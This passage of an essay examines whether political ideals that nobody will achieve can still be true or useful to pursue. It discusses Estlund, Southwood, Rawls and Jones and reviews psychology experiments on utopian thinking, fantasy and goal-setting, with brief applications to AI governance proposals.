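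These answers seem to work against a realist who says an ideal is false because people won't comply with it. They work less well against Hall and Sleat, who warn in *Ethics, morality and the case for realist political theory* against reading realism mainly as a wish for more practical theory. Realists of every kind reject the idea that political theory is applied moral philosophy, and Estlund's step 7 depends on something close to that idea. If justice is a moral standard, selfishness can't lower it. But if justice consists of terms on which people who disagree can live together under one government, then what those people can be moved to accept helps determine what is just. Estlund argues against this view in his book, but the examples about one man's rubbish and one professor's review can't refute it, because they concern private duties.

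A realist of this kind could still have ideals for AI. These would be inspection, bargaining and truce between states that expect to remain rivals, and would not require those states to develop shared values.

The philosopher David Wiens argues, against Estlund, that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands, though he still accepts that justice is moral. The exchange that followed, in Estlund's *Reply to Wiens* (2015) and Wiens's *Rejoinder to Estlund* (2016), was partly about how to define ability. A definition that counted unwilling people as unable would block step 4. But it would also seem to excuse Messy Bill, unless it distinguished his selfishness from the kinds of unwillingness that do excuse people.

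### Southwood's criticism

Southwood argues that Estlund can't combine three views: that principles of justice may demand what people will certainly not do, that they must not demand what people are unable to do, and that practical proposals must be realistic. He does not try to show that justice has to be realistic.

In Southwood's version of the rubbish case, Bill has programmed a powerful robot to stop him if he ever tries to dispose of his rubbish properly. Estlund calls this man Scheming Bill. He would fail if he tried, so by Estlund's definition he is unable to do it. Southwood thinks that if selfishness doesn't excuse Messy Bill, it shouldn't excuse Scheming Bill either, since he deliberately made himself unable. If so, people can have duties they are unable to carry out, and "ought" doesn't imply "can".

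Estlund could avoid this result by saying that he means the "ought" people use when deciding what to do. Scheming Bill can't sensibly decide to do what the robot will prevent. But Southwood thinks people also can't sensibly decide to do something they are certain not to do, so Messy Bill would be excused as well.

He is less sure about the "ought" people use to give advice. A neighbour might tell Bill to dispose of his rubbish properly and add that, if he won't, he should at least pay someone to clean up from time to time. That seems reasonable, although Bill will certainly ignore the first half. Perhaps advice doesn't have to be realistic as long as it comes with a fallback, in which case Estlund's third view is wrong.

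Estlund replies that he means the ordinary moral "ought". Scheming Bill did wrong when he programmed the robot, and that explains his guilt without any further duty to do the impossible. Similarly, a drunk driver who is told he ought to have steered away from an oncoming car can answer that he couldn't, because he was asleep, but he is still to blame for driving drunk. Estlund adds that his argument doesn't depend on whether "ought" implies "can", since selfishness is no excuse either way.

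This reply seems to protect Estlund's main conclusion, but Southwood is right that it has a drawback. Estlund assures readers that justice never demands the impossible, which can comfort those who suspect him of fantasy. But he can give that assurance only if he is willing to defend the principle behind it, and he merely grants it.

The other argument concerns governments. In his 2020 book, Estlund imagines a society whose virulently racist citizens would furiously and successfully resist equal civil rights. He thinks the state is right not to introduce these rights, but that the society is still unjust. Southwood imagines the reverse, a society whose citizens would comply with equal rights but where factions within the state will never agree to introduce them. This society seems unjust too. Yet if a state can't have a duty to do what it will certainly not do, this one has no duty to introduce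 equal rights, even though its citizens would comply. That makes it hard for Estlund to say that justice requires them.

Estlund answers that Southwood has misunderstood how a proposal has to be realistic. The conditions on which the proposal's value depends, such as compliance by citizens, should be likely to hold. In Southwood's society they do hold, so it seems someone could properly propose to its deadlocked leaders that they adopt equal rights.

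The same test applies to proposals about AI, and it gives different results from the complaint that "this will never happen." For example, an inspectorate that companies would obey can be a sound proposal even if the legislature will probably vote it down, while a treaty that both signatories would secretly break can be a bad one even if both are eager to sign it.

### Duties to pursue the impossible

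Estlund mainly defends ideals that people could reach but won't. In *Devoting Ourselves to the Manifestly Unattainable*, Southwood and Wiens consider goals that people know they would fail to reach however hard they tried. In their example, a repressive government is determined to stone a woman to death for adultery in twelve hours, and any attempt to help her escape would lead to her immediate execution. Many people would still feel a duty not to give up on her, which Southwood and Wiens call a hopelessly utopian duty. But if "ought" implies "can", even in a weak sense, nobody can have a duty to save her, so it is unclear what the duty requires.

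They reject four possible answers:

- **Trying to save her.** Someone who tries intends to give herself at least some chance of success. It is irrational to intend this when she knows that she has none.
- **Getting as close as possible.** No available outcome is anything like saving her life, and people who settle for a lesser outcome may already have given up on the original one.
- **Doing one's part.** Whether people have this duty often depends on whether others do their parts, as with the two doctors.
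- **Making the goal feasible and then achieving it.** The philosopher Pablo Gilabert calls this a dynamic duty. It makes sense for many social goals, but nobody can change the circumstances in time to save the woman.

Their own answer is that people can have a duty to devote themselves to saving her. People do this by valuing the outcome and, because of its value, acting in ways that would help if success were feasible, such as protesting and lobbying foreign governments. These acts won't save her, but they honour her status as a person, which a vigil alone would not fully do.

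Southwood and Wiens find a duty to devote oneself to an impossible goal only where there is a value to honour. Where the aim is to bring about more of something good, they think people have no such duty. If nobody can end factory farming, people who want less animal suffering can respond just as well by working to reduce it. They don't have to devote themselves to abolition, though they may still have another kind of duty towards it, such as a duty to do their part. Most arguments for ideal AI institutions also aim at bringing about more good, because they appeal to lower risks or larger benefits. On these arguments, someone certain that a global AI regime is impossible would have no duty to devote herself to it, and could work on whatever else reduces the risk. An argument from people's right to a say in their future might be different, since advocates could honour that right without any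 hope of success.

Southwood and Wiens also consider the possibility that, given human psychology, aiming to abolish factory farming would reduce more suffering than a modest aim would. They argue that even if it did, people couldn't rationally pursue abolition for that reason. They compare this to the case of someone who is bound to miss a deadline but would be less late if he intended to meet it. He has a reason to get himself to form the intention, but he can't rationally form it just because having it would be useful.

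An advocate faces a problem if she thinks an AI treaty is impossible but urges others to aim for it because aiming high gets more done. Her plan works best if they don't share her belief. She could avoid this problem by asking them to get as close to the treaty as they can, if a partial version would do some good.

### When a true ideal discourages people

Southwood points out that a true claim about what someone ought to do can be the wrong thing to say to them. Telling a teenager that he ought to clean his room may make him less likely to do it. But Wiens suggested to Southwood that a wildly unrealistic recommendation about climate change might lead people to recognise the scale of the emergency and do what they can. Publishing an ideal of AI governance also has consequences, and we can't tell what they will be just from the ideal being true.

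When Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objected that idealistic theory can cause resignation or demoralisation, Estlund replied that he had already granted this danger and added that excessive realism has dangers too. In *Utopophobia*, he notes that before most great social achievements, people doubted they were possible.

If Estlund is right, an ideal is not mistaken just because nobody will carry it out. But this does not answer the motivational objection, which is about an ideal's effects. His defence may even strengthen that objection, because he asks readers to accept that a society can have a duty to do something, be able to do it, and still be almost certain not to. Expectancy-value theory predicts that readers who believe this about an ideal will do little to bring it about, however sound they think it is.

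## Does political hope need an ideal that could be reached?

Estlund argues that whether an ideal is true doesn't depend on how likely people are to achieve it. John Rawls wanted ideals to be true and to give people a reason for hope. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that people's hope for their society depends on believing that a reasonably just democracy is possible, in a world where other societies are reasonably just too. If he is right, theorists have a reason to propose realistic ideals even if unrealistic ones can be true, because people who think an ideal is impossible can't hope for it and may stop trying to achieve it.

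### Rawls's realistic utopia

The book extends Rawls's theory of justice from a single country to relations between countries. Rawls describes a "Society of Peoples" made up of liberal democracies and "decent" regimes, which are not liberal but respect human rights and give their citizens a real part in political decisions. Its members follow fair rules in dealing with one another and do not go to war to gain territory or spread a religion.

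This society is utopian because Rawls uses moral ideals to describe what it should be like. To count as realistic, it must work with people's actual psychology and be stable because those who grow up under just institutions come to support them. Its principles must also be workable. For example, Rawls compares citizens by their rights, opportunities and income, which others can observe, because nobody could apply a principle that required measuring a whole people's overall utility.

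Rawls's evidence that such a world is possible comes mostly from history. Well-ordered democracies, he says, do not fight one another. Until the end of the seventeenth century or later, most people thought a religiously divided state was heading for disaster, and they were wrong. The religious example seems especially useful because it shows how badly people can misjudge what is possible. But Rawls admits that existing institutions don't fix the limits of the possible, because people can change them. Anyone trying to draw those limits has to rely on "conjecture and speculation".

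Rawls claims only that the Society of Peoples could exist somewhere at some time, not that it ever will. He also requires that it fit the deep tendencies of the social world, since logical possibility alone is not enough. People with good reasons to believe it is possible in this sense can reasonably hope that they or others will someday achieve it, and can work towards it now. Whether or not they succeed, he writes, this "suffices to banish the dangers of resignation and cynicism". The goal also gives meaning to what they do today. He argues that even after the Holocaust, people who let such evils destroy their hope complete the wrongdoers' victory.

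Rawls therefore needs his ideal to be feasible, even if it is improbable. But he has said only that belief in a possible just society is enough to prevent cynicism, and other beliefs might prevent it too. He comes closest to claiming that this belief is necessary on the book's last page, where he says that if a just Society of Peoples is impossible and human beings are largely amoral, one might ask, with Kant, whether it is worthwhile for them to live on the earth. Much of the bleakness in that question comes from the assumption that people are amoral. Someone could think a just world is impossible because countries will always misread one another's intentions, and still think most people are fairly decent.

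### Kant and the highest good

*Ideal Theory as Faith*, a chapter of Jones's *Apocalypse without God* (2022), traces Rawls's view of hope to Kant. Kant argued that people have a moral duty to promote the highest good, a world in which happiness is in proportion to virtue. If the highest good were impossible, the moral law would require people to pursue an imaginary end, and would therefore be false. So people who accept the moral law must believe that the highest good is possible.

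Kant thought this belief required belief in God, immortality and freedom. Only a good and all-powerful God could ensure that virtue and happiness match in the end. Only an immortal soul could make continual progress towards a perfect will, and only a free one could act morally. Kant held that morality requires belief in God and immortality, and that reason permits it because nobody can disprove either, though he didn't claim to prove them.

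A sceptic about ideals can share Kant's premise that nobody has a duty to pursue the impossible. The sceptic claims that an ideal is impossible and concludes that nobody has a duty to pursue it, while Kant starts from the duty and concludes that the ideal is possible. Kant's inference seems riskier, since when a ship is sinking, for example, we find out whether anyone can reach it before we decide who has a duty to go.

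People can also promote something that they cannot fully achieve. A doctor, for example, can promote health even if a world without illness is impossible. A duty to promote the highest good therefore seems to show, at most, that people can bring the world closer to it.

Rawls kept the structure of Kant's argument and removed God from it. Jones connects this to Rawls's life. Rawls had considered becoming a priest or minister, but lost his Christian faith after serving in the Second World War. He had heard a preacher tell American troops that God would help them kill the Japanese, a friend had died on an expedition that Rawls nearly joined, and he had learned of the Holocaust. He went on hoping for what Kant called a realm of ends, which Rawls understood as a society whose members live under just conditions. He thought that to believe this is possible, people must believe that nature and society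 contain forces that tend to support it in the long run.

### Does ideal theory rest on faith?

Jones thinks this secular belief rests on faith just as much as the religious beliefs that Rawls gave up. His target is theory that describes the most just society that could ever exist, so that people can steer towards it. He argues as follows:

1. To defend such a theory, its author must show that its principles would still be right in the society it describes.
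2. That society is probably generations away, so showing this takes reliable predictions about science, technology, economics and politics in the distant future.
3. Nobody can make such predictions reliably.
4. So nobody can plausibly defend such a theory.

Past inventions support the second step. A right to healthcare made little sense when doctors could cure almost nothing, and the printing press helped create the idea of a free press. Rawls wrote his principles for a society with moderate scarcity. If new technology produced far more than everyone needed, arguments about how to share income might seem quaint, and people might argue instead about something nobody has thought of yet.

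For the third step, Jones relies on Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments. Professors, journalists and intelligence analysts predict events such as elections and wars, and Tetlock checks whether they were right. Their accuracy falls towards chance when they predict five years ahead. The rare events that change societies most are among the hardest to predict.

A defender of ideal theory might answer that it needs only very general predictions, such as that people will go on disagreeing about religion. Jones replies that many small surprises can add up to a society that nobody expected. This seems a good reason to distrust a detailed constitution for the far future. It is a weaker objection to Rawls's claim about hope, which requires that some reasonably just society be possible but not that we know which is best. Tetlock's forecasters tried to predict what would happen,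 which is harder than saying what could happen. For example, we can be fairly sure that more than one party could win an election ten years from now, even though nobody can say which one will.

But Rawls also requires that the possibility fit the deep tendencies of society, and this requirement is more open to objection. To know that these tendencies favour justice in the long run, he would need to know something about the direction of history. Jones sees little evidence for any such direction, and points to slavery, colonialism and climate change.

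He still allows people to hope for utopia, because the uncertainty that prevents anyone from showing that an ideal society will work also prevents anyone from ruling it out. They may hope for one on faith, as religious believers do, as long as they don't expect everyone else to adopt it as a common goal.

### How likely must the object of hope be?

Whether Jones is right to leave room for this hope depends on what hope is. The standard philosophical account is that hoping for something means desiring it and believing it is possible but not certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) contrasts this with optimism, which involves thinking the outcome is more likely than not, or at least more likely than other people think the evidence shows. A patient can hope for a miraculous cure without being optimistic.

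Many philosophers now think hope takes more than the desire and belief in the standard account. Two dissidents in a dictatorship might both long for free elections and both put the chance of seeing them at 1%, yet one is full of hope and the other despairs. Some philosophers add that a hopeful person sees a way the outcome could come about and takes it to be a genuine possibility. Others add that hope depends on attention. On their view, the hopeful dissident keeps her mind on the fact that elections are possible, while the despairing one can think only of how unlikely they are.

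| Account | What hope involves | How likely the outcome must seem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | Desire, and belief that the outcome is possible but not certain | Any chance above zero |
| Aquinas, on everyday hope | A future good that is possible but difficult to obtain | Any chance above zero, unless the good is easy to get |
| Descartes | Desire, and a disposition to think the outcome likely | Likely, but not certain |
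| Seeing a way | Desire, belief in possibility, and a way there that seems genuinely open | No fixed minimum, but bare possibility is not enough |
| Attention | Desire, belief in possibility, and a disposition to focus on the outcome as possible | No fixed minimum, but long odds may make the focus harder to keep |

On all of these accounts except Descartes's, people can hope for a very improbable ideal. Jones cites Adrienne Martin's book *How We Hope*, in which she argues that an outcome need only be possible for people to be permitted to hope for it and to act on that hope. But on all of these accounts, including Descartes's, people cannot hope for something they believe to be impossible.

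If hope is what keeps people working, a drop from a 1% chance of reaching the ideal to no chance should matter a great deal, because it leaves them nothing to hope for. Hope is still permissible after a drop from 40% to 1%. Expectancy-value theory instead predicts that the drop from 40% to 1% removes almost all of a person's motivation, and that losing the last 1% hardly matters. Both could be partly right, since people who are allowed to hope may still hope only faintly.

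The view that hope requires seeing a way to the outcome also exposes a weakness in Rawls's realistic utopia. Much of his argument that a just society is possible concerns whether it would last once people had grown up in it. A reader could accept all of that and still see no way to get there from the present, much like Gillis's reader who has a blueprint but no roadmap. On this view, she would have no hope, even though she agreed with Rawls that the society was possible.

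*Rawls and the Rediscovery of Liberal Hope* (2025) makes a related criticism of Rawls's earlier work and traces a change in his thinking. In *A Theory of Justice* he was often wary of hope, partly for reasons he shared with Hobbes, who thought that people with an equal hope of getting what they want become rivals. He relied instead on optimism, expecting that a just society would not suffer much from envy. The economic growth of the time had a good deal of influence on that expectation. By the 1990s he had fallen back on a "reasonable faith" that a just society is possible. But someone can have this faith and still despair of achieving one, so she also needs hope to stay committed through setbacks.

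The criticism seems right, and it still applies to Rawls's claim in *The Law of Peoples* that a well-founded belief "suffices". Good reasons to think a just society possible entitle people to hope for it, but don't guarantee that they will hope, or that those who do will act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether hope motivates people beyond the desire it contains. The doubt is old. In Hesiod's story of Pandora, hope stays in the jar after the evils have escaped, and scholars still disagree about whether it is a comfort that rouses people to act or the idle hope of a man who should be working.

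### Hoping for the ideal and hoping for progress

The political realist William Galston also challenges Rawls's argument. In *What "Realistic Utopias" Are and Aren't*, he argues that people can resist cynicism and work for improvement without believing that a just society is possible. For example, a judge may expect that some corruption will always exist and still refuse bribes, convict officials who take them, and be glad when bribery declines.

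Someone like this judge can hope that a particular injustice will end, which requires no picture of an ideal society. If she has such a picture, she can also hope that her country will come closer to it, even if she is certain that the country will never reach it. Only a hope that the ideal society will one day exist requires her to believe that it could.

Jones accepts that progress against particular injustices is enough for some people but thinks others need more. A new government or court can undo a reform, so hope that rests on short-term progress is fragile. People also can't tell whether a reform leads towards the most just society or away from it. Without an ideal, he writes, their work may feel like a random walk. Utopian hope lets them see their work as part of a long development, as in Martin Luther King's remark that the arc of the moral universe bends towards justice.

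These worries are real, but utopian hope does little to remove them. A parliament can repeal a law just as easily when the law's supporters believe in utopia. And if Jones is right that nobody can identify the most just society, nobody can know that a reform leads towards it. He compares pursuing long-term political goals to a medical student giving up full-time work at a homeless shelter so that she can later treat the poor as a doctor. But the student knows what a doctor is and which exams she has to pass. Faith in an unknown ideal can make people feel that they are on the right path, and this may keep some of them going, but it can't help them work out which reforms lead to that ideal.

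Galston therefore seems right that people don't generally need to believe a just society is possible in order to act politically. Rawls may still be right about people who work only toward that goal. If they come to think it is impossible, they may not find smaller gains an adequate substitute.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *Ethical Idealism* (1987) that pursuing an ideal nobody can realise can be rational because of the good it does along the way. On his view, an ideal's value doesn't depend on anyone reaching it. For instance, a proofreader who aims for a book without misprints will probably miss one, but she may catch more than a colleague who would be satisfied with leaving ten.

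The proofreader can't hope for a perfect book if she is sure it is impossible, but she can hope for a better one. She can also avoid the problem Southwood and Wiens raised about intending the impossible merely because the intention is useful. She intends to correct every misprint she finds, which she can do, and uses the idea of a perfect book only as a guide.

Rescher's defence works only if pursuing an ideal does some good, and the historian E. H. Carr gave a political example in which it may have done great harm. He blamed utopian thinking, particularly the belief that nations' interests are naturally in harmony, for British and French policies that helped bring about the Second World War. Rawls concedes that Carr may have been right, but replies that Carr was describing the wishful thinking of powerful politicians. Rawls himself didn't want governments to act as if his ideal already existed.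 He thought liberal and decent peoples could easily ban nuclear weapons among themselves, but should keep some as long as there were outlaw states to deter.

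## What do experiments show about imagined ideal societies and impossible goals?

Galston's judge works against corruption without any picture of an ideal society, while Jones thinks some people need such a picture to keep going. Over the past decade, a few teams of psychologists have asked people to imagine an ideal society, then measured how they felt about their own and what they said they would do to change it. Older experiments deal with impossible work goals and daydreams about personal success.

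The studies of ideal societies build on a 1990 argument by the sociologist Ruth Levitas that utopias have at least three functions. The first is *change*, in which people treat the ideal as a goal and try to bring society closer to it. The motivational objection concerns this function. In *criticism*, people judge their own society against the ideal and become less satisfied with it. In *compensation*, they take comfort in the ideal as an escape instead of acting.

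### Imagining an ideal society

Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, tested all three of Levitas's functions. Their Study 1 was an online survey of 341 people: 101 Americans, 102 Britons questioned just after the Brexit referendum, and 138 Americans questioned a month after the 2016 presidential election. Participants spent about five minutes describing their ideal society. They then rated how often they thought about ideal societies and how worthwhile they found it, which gave a "utopianism" score. Other questions covered each function. For change, participants rated how much they wanted to take actions such as volunteering, donating money or talking to their families about the need for change. For criticism, they rated their satisfaction with society and their "system justification", the tendency to see the social system as fair and legitimate. For compensation,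 they rated the appeal of escapist daydreams.

In all three samples, people with higher utopianism scores were more willing to act for change and also more drawn to escapism. The results for criticism were less consistent. Utopianism went with lower satisfaction and lower system justification in the first American sample and the British one, but not among Americans after the election. (Kashima and Fernando, in *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a later review by two members of the team, say the criticism result held in all three samples, but the original paper reports it in only two.)

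These correlations don't show that thinking about ideals makes anyone more willing to act. Campaigning may instead lead people to think about ideal societies. The link with escapism is also doubtful, because someone with a lively imagination will score higher on both scales.

Study 2 avoids both problems because it was an experiment, with 201 Americans randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups wrote about their ideal society, and two of these then answered further questions about either the ideal or the present society. The fourth group went straight to the final questionnaire. On a seven-point scale, willingness to act for change averaged 4.76 among people who had imagined an ideal and 4.34 among those who had not. The difference was about a third of the typical spread between individuals (*d* = 0.34), which is conventionally considered between small and medium. Imagining an ideal had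 somewhat larger effects on criticism, lowering satisfaction (*d* = 0.45) and system justification (*d* = 0.50). Escapism hardly differed between the groups (*d* = 0.09).

The experiment therefore supports change and criticism, and gives no sign of compensation. It also gives reason for some caution about the paper's headline figure, an effect of 0.66 on willingness to act. That figure is an average across all three studies, including the correlations from Study 1, which were stronger and can't show cause. The figure of 0.34 is a better guide to the effect of prompting people to imagine an ideal.

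One weakness of Study 2 is that the fourth group wrote nothing, so perhaps any writing about society would have had the same effect. To address this, Study 3 divided 197 Americans into five groups. Of the two comparison groups, one wrote about an ordinary day and the other about society as it is. A third group described only an ideal society, a fourth described the ideal and then the present, and a fifth did the reverse. After a short distraction task, identifying American states by their shapes, everyone answered the same questions as before.

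People who had described only the ideal, or the ideal and then the present, were more willing to act and more critical than the comparison groups. People who had described the present and then the ideal did not differ detectably from the comparison groups on any measure, so writing about society, even an ideal one, was not enough by itself.

The researchers had expected the order to matter because of work by the psychologist Gabriele Oettingen on what she calls mental contrasting, which is imagining a desired future and then thinking about the present obstacles to it. A student who pictures a good grade and then thinks about her unfinished reading starts to see the reading as an obstacle. If she thinks about the reading first and then pictures the grade, she may just feel better.

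Study 3 supports only part of this account. Oettingen's research suggests that imagining the future without the obstacles does not increase commitment, yet people in Study 3 who described only their ideal society were as willing to act as those who went on to describe the present. The researchers suggest that it is hard to think about a utopia without comparing it to the world one lives in, so these people made the comparison unprompted. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the result. The groups were also small, at about 40 people each. By the researchers' own calculation, Studies 2 and 3 had only a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit from deliberate contrasting.

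The bigger limitation is that these studies recorded what people said they would like to do, not what they did. Participants answered minutes after describing a perfect society and didn't have to commit any time or money. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and say it was hard to avoid because everyone imagines a different utopia, so no single action would count as working towards it.

### Other people's ideals

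The participants in these studies invented their own ideals, so they presumably liked them. People who read a proposal for governing AI are given someone else's ideal, which they may not like.

In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues gave people a ready-made vision of an ideal society. One group read about a "Green" city with clean energy, protected habitats and just enough for everyone to avoid poverty. Another read about a "Sci-Fi" city where advanced computers and robots met nearly every human need and everyone had material wealth. A comparison group described an ordinary day. In the first experiment, with 124 Americans, the three groups did not differ significantly, on average, in willingness to change society, in criticism or in escapism.

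A difference appeared only when the researchers accounted for how much people liked what they had read. Among readers of the Green vision, those who liked it more were much more willing to act for change (*d* = 0.89). Among readers of the Sci-Fi vision, the link was weak and could have been due to chance (*d* = 0.26).

This experiment also measured behaviour by giving each participant a one-dollar bonus, any of which they could donate to four charities. People who liked the Green vision more were more likely to give to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, while liking the Sci-Fi vision showed no such link. However, readers of the Green vision were not significantly more likely to give than readers of the Sci-Fi vision. The researchers chose at random which vision people read, but they couldn't choose who would like it. Committed environmentalists probably liked the Green city more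 and would have given to the Sierra Club anyway. This weakens the donations as evidence that the Green vision motivated people, although it is still informative that liking the Sci-Fi city went with no extra motivation.

The second experiment was larger, with 288 Americans, and its results were clearer. Readers of the Green vision said they were more likely than readers of the Sci-Fi vision or the comparison group to do things like sign environmental petitions in the next year. They also agreed more strongly that ordinary people could help bring the vision about. This belief, called participative efficacy, statistically accounted for part of the Green vision's effect on how much people strove to protect the environment. This effect was stronger among people who liked the vision. The test favoured the Green vision, though, because it listed environmental actions but no equivalent actions for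 supporters of the Sci-Fi city.

The researchers offer three explanations for the Sci-Fi vision's failure to motivate. People may think technology is already heading that way, so nobody needs to campaign for it. They may think only scientists and engineers can build it. Or it may seem so far in the future that they will never live in it. The first two have little to do with whether the vision is attainable, because people could expect it to be achieved and still believe their own effort would make no difference.

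Participative efficacy also differs from believing that the goal will be reached. Someone can think a green society is unlikely and still believe that ordinary people can move their own society closer to it. If the same holds for AI governance, most readers might not be motivated by a treaty between great powers, however likely they think it is, because they see no part in it for themselves.

Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Utopianism and Politics*, tested the common view that the left is utopian and the right is attached to the status quo. They used seven sets of survey data from 1,413 people in the United States and Australia, collected between 2015 and 2023. In the United States, people at both ends of the political spectrum scored somewhat higher on utopianism than people in the middle. In Australia, the left scored higher, though in the later surveys scores also rose a little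 on the right.

All of these differences were small. Political orientation, age, gender and survey date together accounted for about 5% of the variation in utopianism in the United States and 9% in Australia. The samples did not represent either country, and especially few people placed themselves on the far right (three in the 2022 Australian survey and none in the 2023 survey). Still, average scores were near or slightly above the middle of the scale in every survey, so interest in ideal societies doesn't seem limited to one side of politics.

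The surveys also asked whether thinking about an ideal society could be dangerous. People who enjoyed such thinking were less likely to agree, but the link was only moderate, so some people both value ideals and worry about them. Younger people were warier than older people in both countries. Fernando and colleagues speculate that climate change and the pandemic may have reduced young people's faith that society can improve. Such a loss of faith would be the kind of discouragement the objection describes, but the surveys' questions about danger didn't ask whether an ideal was out of reach.

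The same paper points out a difficulty with another experiment, by Badaan and colleagues (2022), which also found that utopian thinking can motivate collective action. Participants read about a green society with a diverse population, features that appeal more to the left. If conservatives respond less to this kind of vision, they may be rejecting its content rather than ideals in general.

### Fantasies that take the place of effort

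Oettingen's research is the main evidence that imagining a good future can reduce effort. In a study published in 2002, she and Doris Mayer followed German graduates who were looking for work. Those who had more positive fantasies about getting a job sent out fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less two years later, whereas those who *expected* to get a job did better.

Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive Fantasies about Idealized Futures Sap Energy*, ran experiments to find out why. In one, they asked some students to imagine that the coming week would go wonderfully and others to write down whatever came to mind about it. The first group felt less energetic and got less done that week. In other experiments, they found signs of lower energy in physiological measures such as blood pressure. Their explanation is that people who savour an imagined success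 relax as though they had already achieved it.

Levitas called this compensation, and it works differently from discouragement. Discouraged people think the goal is too far away, while Oettingen's daydreamers behave as if they had already reached it. An advocate might describe the ideal in warmer detail to make it feel closer to discouraged people, but this could make things worse for daydreamers.

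Most of this research is about personal wishes, such as a grade or a job. An exception is *Positive Fantasies Dampen Charitable Giving When Many Resources Are Demanded*, in which Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen (2013) asked people to imagine the resolution of a crisis, such as a shortage of medicine in a poor country. This made them less willing to give large amounts of money, time or effort, but no less willing to give small ones. The result may help reconcile Oettingen's work with the studies of ideal societies, where participants only ticked boxes about volunteering or donated part of a dollar. On this evidence, an ideal could increase small commitments, such as signing a petition, while reducing large ones, such as spending five years on a treaty. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of commitment in the same study of an ideal society.

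The instructions may matter too. Oettingen usually tells people to enjoy the fantasy freely. Fernando and Burden's team asked people to describe a society, which takes more thought and may prompt comparison with their own. If so, a detailed plan for an AI inspectorate is less likely to become a daydream than a film about a world without disease.

Oettingen's remedy for idle fantasy is mental contrasting, which makes people respond more strongly to their own expectations of success. The 2018 study left this effect out. In an experiment by Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), contrasting a goal with its obstacles made people more committed to it if they thought they were likely to succeed, and less committed if they thought they were unlikely to. This is useful for personal goals because it frees people to give up a hopeless wish and pursue a better one.

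If imagining a utopia motivates people through mental contrasting, it should increase motivation in those who think their utopia is achievable and reduce it in those who don't. An average increase of a third of a standard deviation could then hide a larger increase in some people and a decrease in others. The 2018 researchers suggested, but did not test, that people might become more motivated when their utopia seems likely or at least approachable, and more escapist when it seems distant.

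### Goals that nobody can reach

Psychologists who study work goals have set people impossible targets. Edwin Locke, a founder of goal-setting theory, found over many experiments that people given specific, hard goals did more than people given easy ones. In an experiment published in 1982, he gave participants a short brainstorming task with targets that ranged from very easy to impossible. Their output rose with the target until they reached the limit of their ability, then stayed level even when the target was far beyond that limit.

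This seems to contradict expectancy-value theory partly because the two kinds of research compare different people. Among people with the same goal, the more confident usually do better. But people with a hard goal usually do better than people with an easy one, even though they are less confident of reaching it, because someone who meets an easy target can stop.

The task also matters. People told to list more ideas in a minute than anyone could list can still add one more, and each idea counts, so the goal is impossible but approachable. The task also ends before repeated failure can wear them down, and it doesn't depend on anyone else. The same reasoning may not apply to an all-or-nothing treaty, a kind of goal Locke's participants never faced.

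Miriam Erez and Isaac Zidon found a limit to Locke's result. In *Effect of Goal Acceptance on the Relationship of Goal Difficulty to Performance* (1984), they gave technicians and engineers increasingly difficult goals on a test of perceptual speed and asked whether they accepted each one. As the goals became harder, people performed better if they accepted them and worse if they rejected them. Erez and Zidon also deliberately lowered acceptance in one part of the experiment, which makes it more likely that acceptance, and not simply difficulty, was responsible.

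People who considered their goal too hard did less than they had shown they could do, which is much like the discouragement that critics of ideals have in mind. But this happened only when they rejected the goal, and Locke's results show that people don't always reject impossible goals.

Getting people to accept a goal is probably harder in politics than in an experiment. Participants in an experiment have already agreed to take part and will finish within the hour, whereas readers of an ideal have agreed to nothing and can stop reading at any time. Rejecting an ideal doesn't necessarily mean doing less for more modest reforms. The engineers who rejected a goal had no other goal to turn to, but a disappointed supporter of a world regime could still work on national safety standards.

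### Does it matter how reachable the ideal seems?

In Study 2 of the 2018 experiments, one group answered questions about how likely their utopia was and what ordinary citizens could do to bring it about. The answers could have shown whether people who thought their utopia was unlikely were less willing to act, but the researchers included the questions only to keep people's minds on the ideal and did not analyse the answers.

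The researchers report that this group was about as willing to act as people who had imagined an ideal without considering its chances. If thinking about the odds alone put people off, this group might have been less willing. But each group had only about 50 people, and the questions about citizens' role could have offset any discouragement from the questions about likelihood.

We also don't know how far out of reach people's ideals were. Psychologists led by Matthew Hornsey asked people around the world to rate their ideal society from 0 to 100 on qualities such as equality of opportunity, freedom and safety from crime. Kashima and Fernando report that country averages ranged from about 61 in South Korea to about 84 in Mexico. Many participants who wrote about a "utopia" may therefore have imagined something like a safer and fairer version of their own country, which they could well have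 considered achievable.

In *(Im)possible Worlds*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, Panayiotou (2020) compared imagining ideal futures with imagining realistic ones. In a pilot study with 184 Americans, he asked some participants to list three ideal improvements to American society by 2040 and to let their imaginations run freely. He asked others to list three realistic improvements and to stay matter-of-fact. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth did neither. All participants then rated how much influence 34 social groups have and how much they ought to have. A strong positive correlation between a person's two sets of ratings means that they think the right groups have power.

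Among people who had not listed ideal improvements, the relationship between the two sets of ratings was slight, averaging about 0.19 on a scale similar to a correlation. Among those who had, it averaged about zero (*d* = 0.36). Listing realistic improvements made no difference. In a second study, 146 Americans wrote a paragraph about either an ideal or a realistic future, and writing about the ideal again led to more criticism (*d* = 0.44). On this measure, less realistic visions made people more critical of the present.

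When Panayiotou asked participants directly whether the American system was fair, their answers depended on their politics. After imagining an ideal future, strong liberals rated the system as less fair and conservatives rated it as more fair. Panayiotou suggests that conservatives find the uncertainty of an idealistic vision threatening, so they defend the existing system. This would be another way for an ideal to backfire, by making people oppose it rather than feel discouraged by it.

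He did not find the same pattern in two further studies that he ran just before elections. Three days before the American election of 2016, he asked 209 people to imagine either an ideal society or an ideal daily routine. Those who imagined the society rated the system as less fair, whichever party they supported. This supports the earlier finding that ideals make people more critical, and suggests that the effect comes from thinking about society and not from idealistic thinking in general. His study of 398 people before the British election of 2017 found a difference in the same direction, but it was just short of statistical significance. In that study, people who had listed ideal improvements scored lower on a check of idealistic beliefs when they should have scored higher, so the task may not have worked as he intended.

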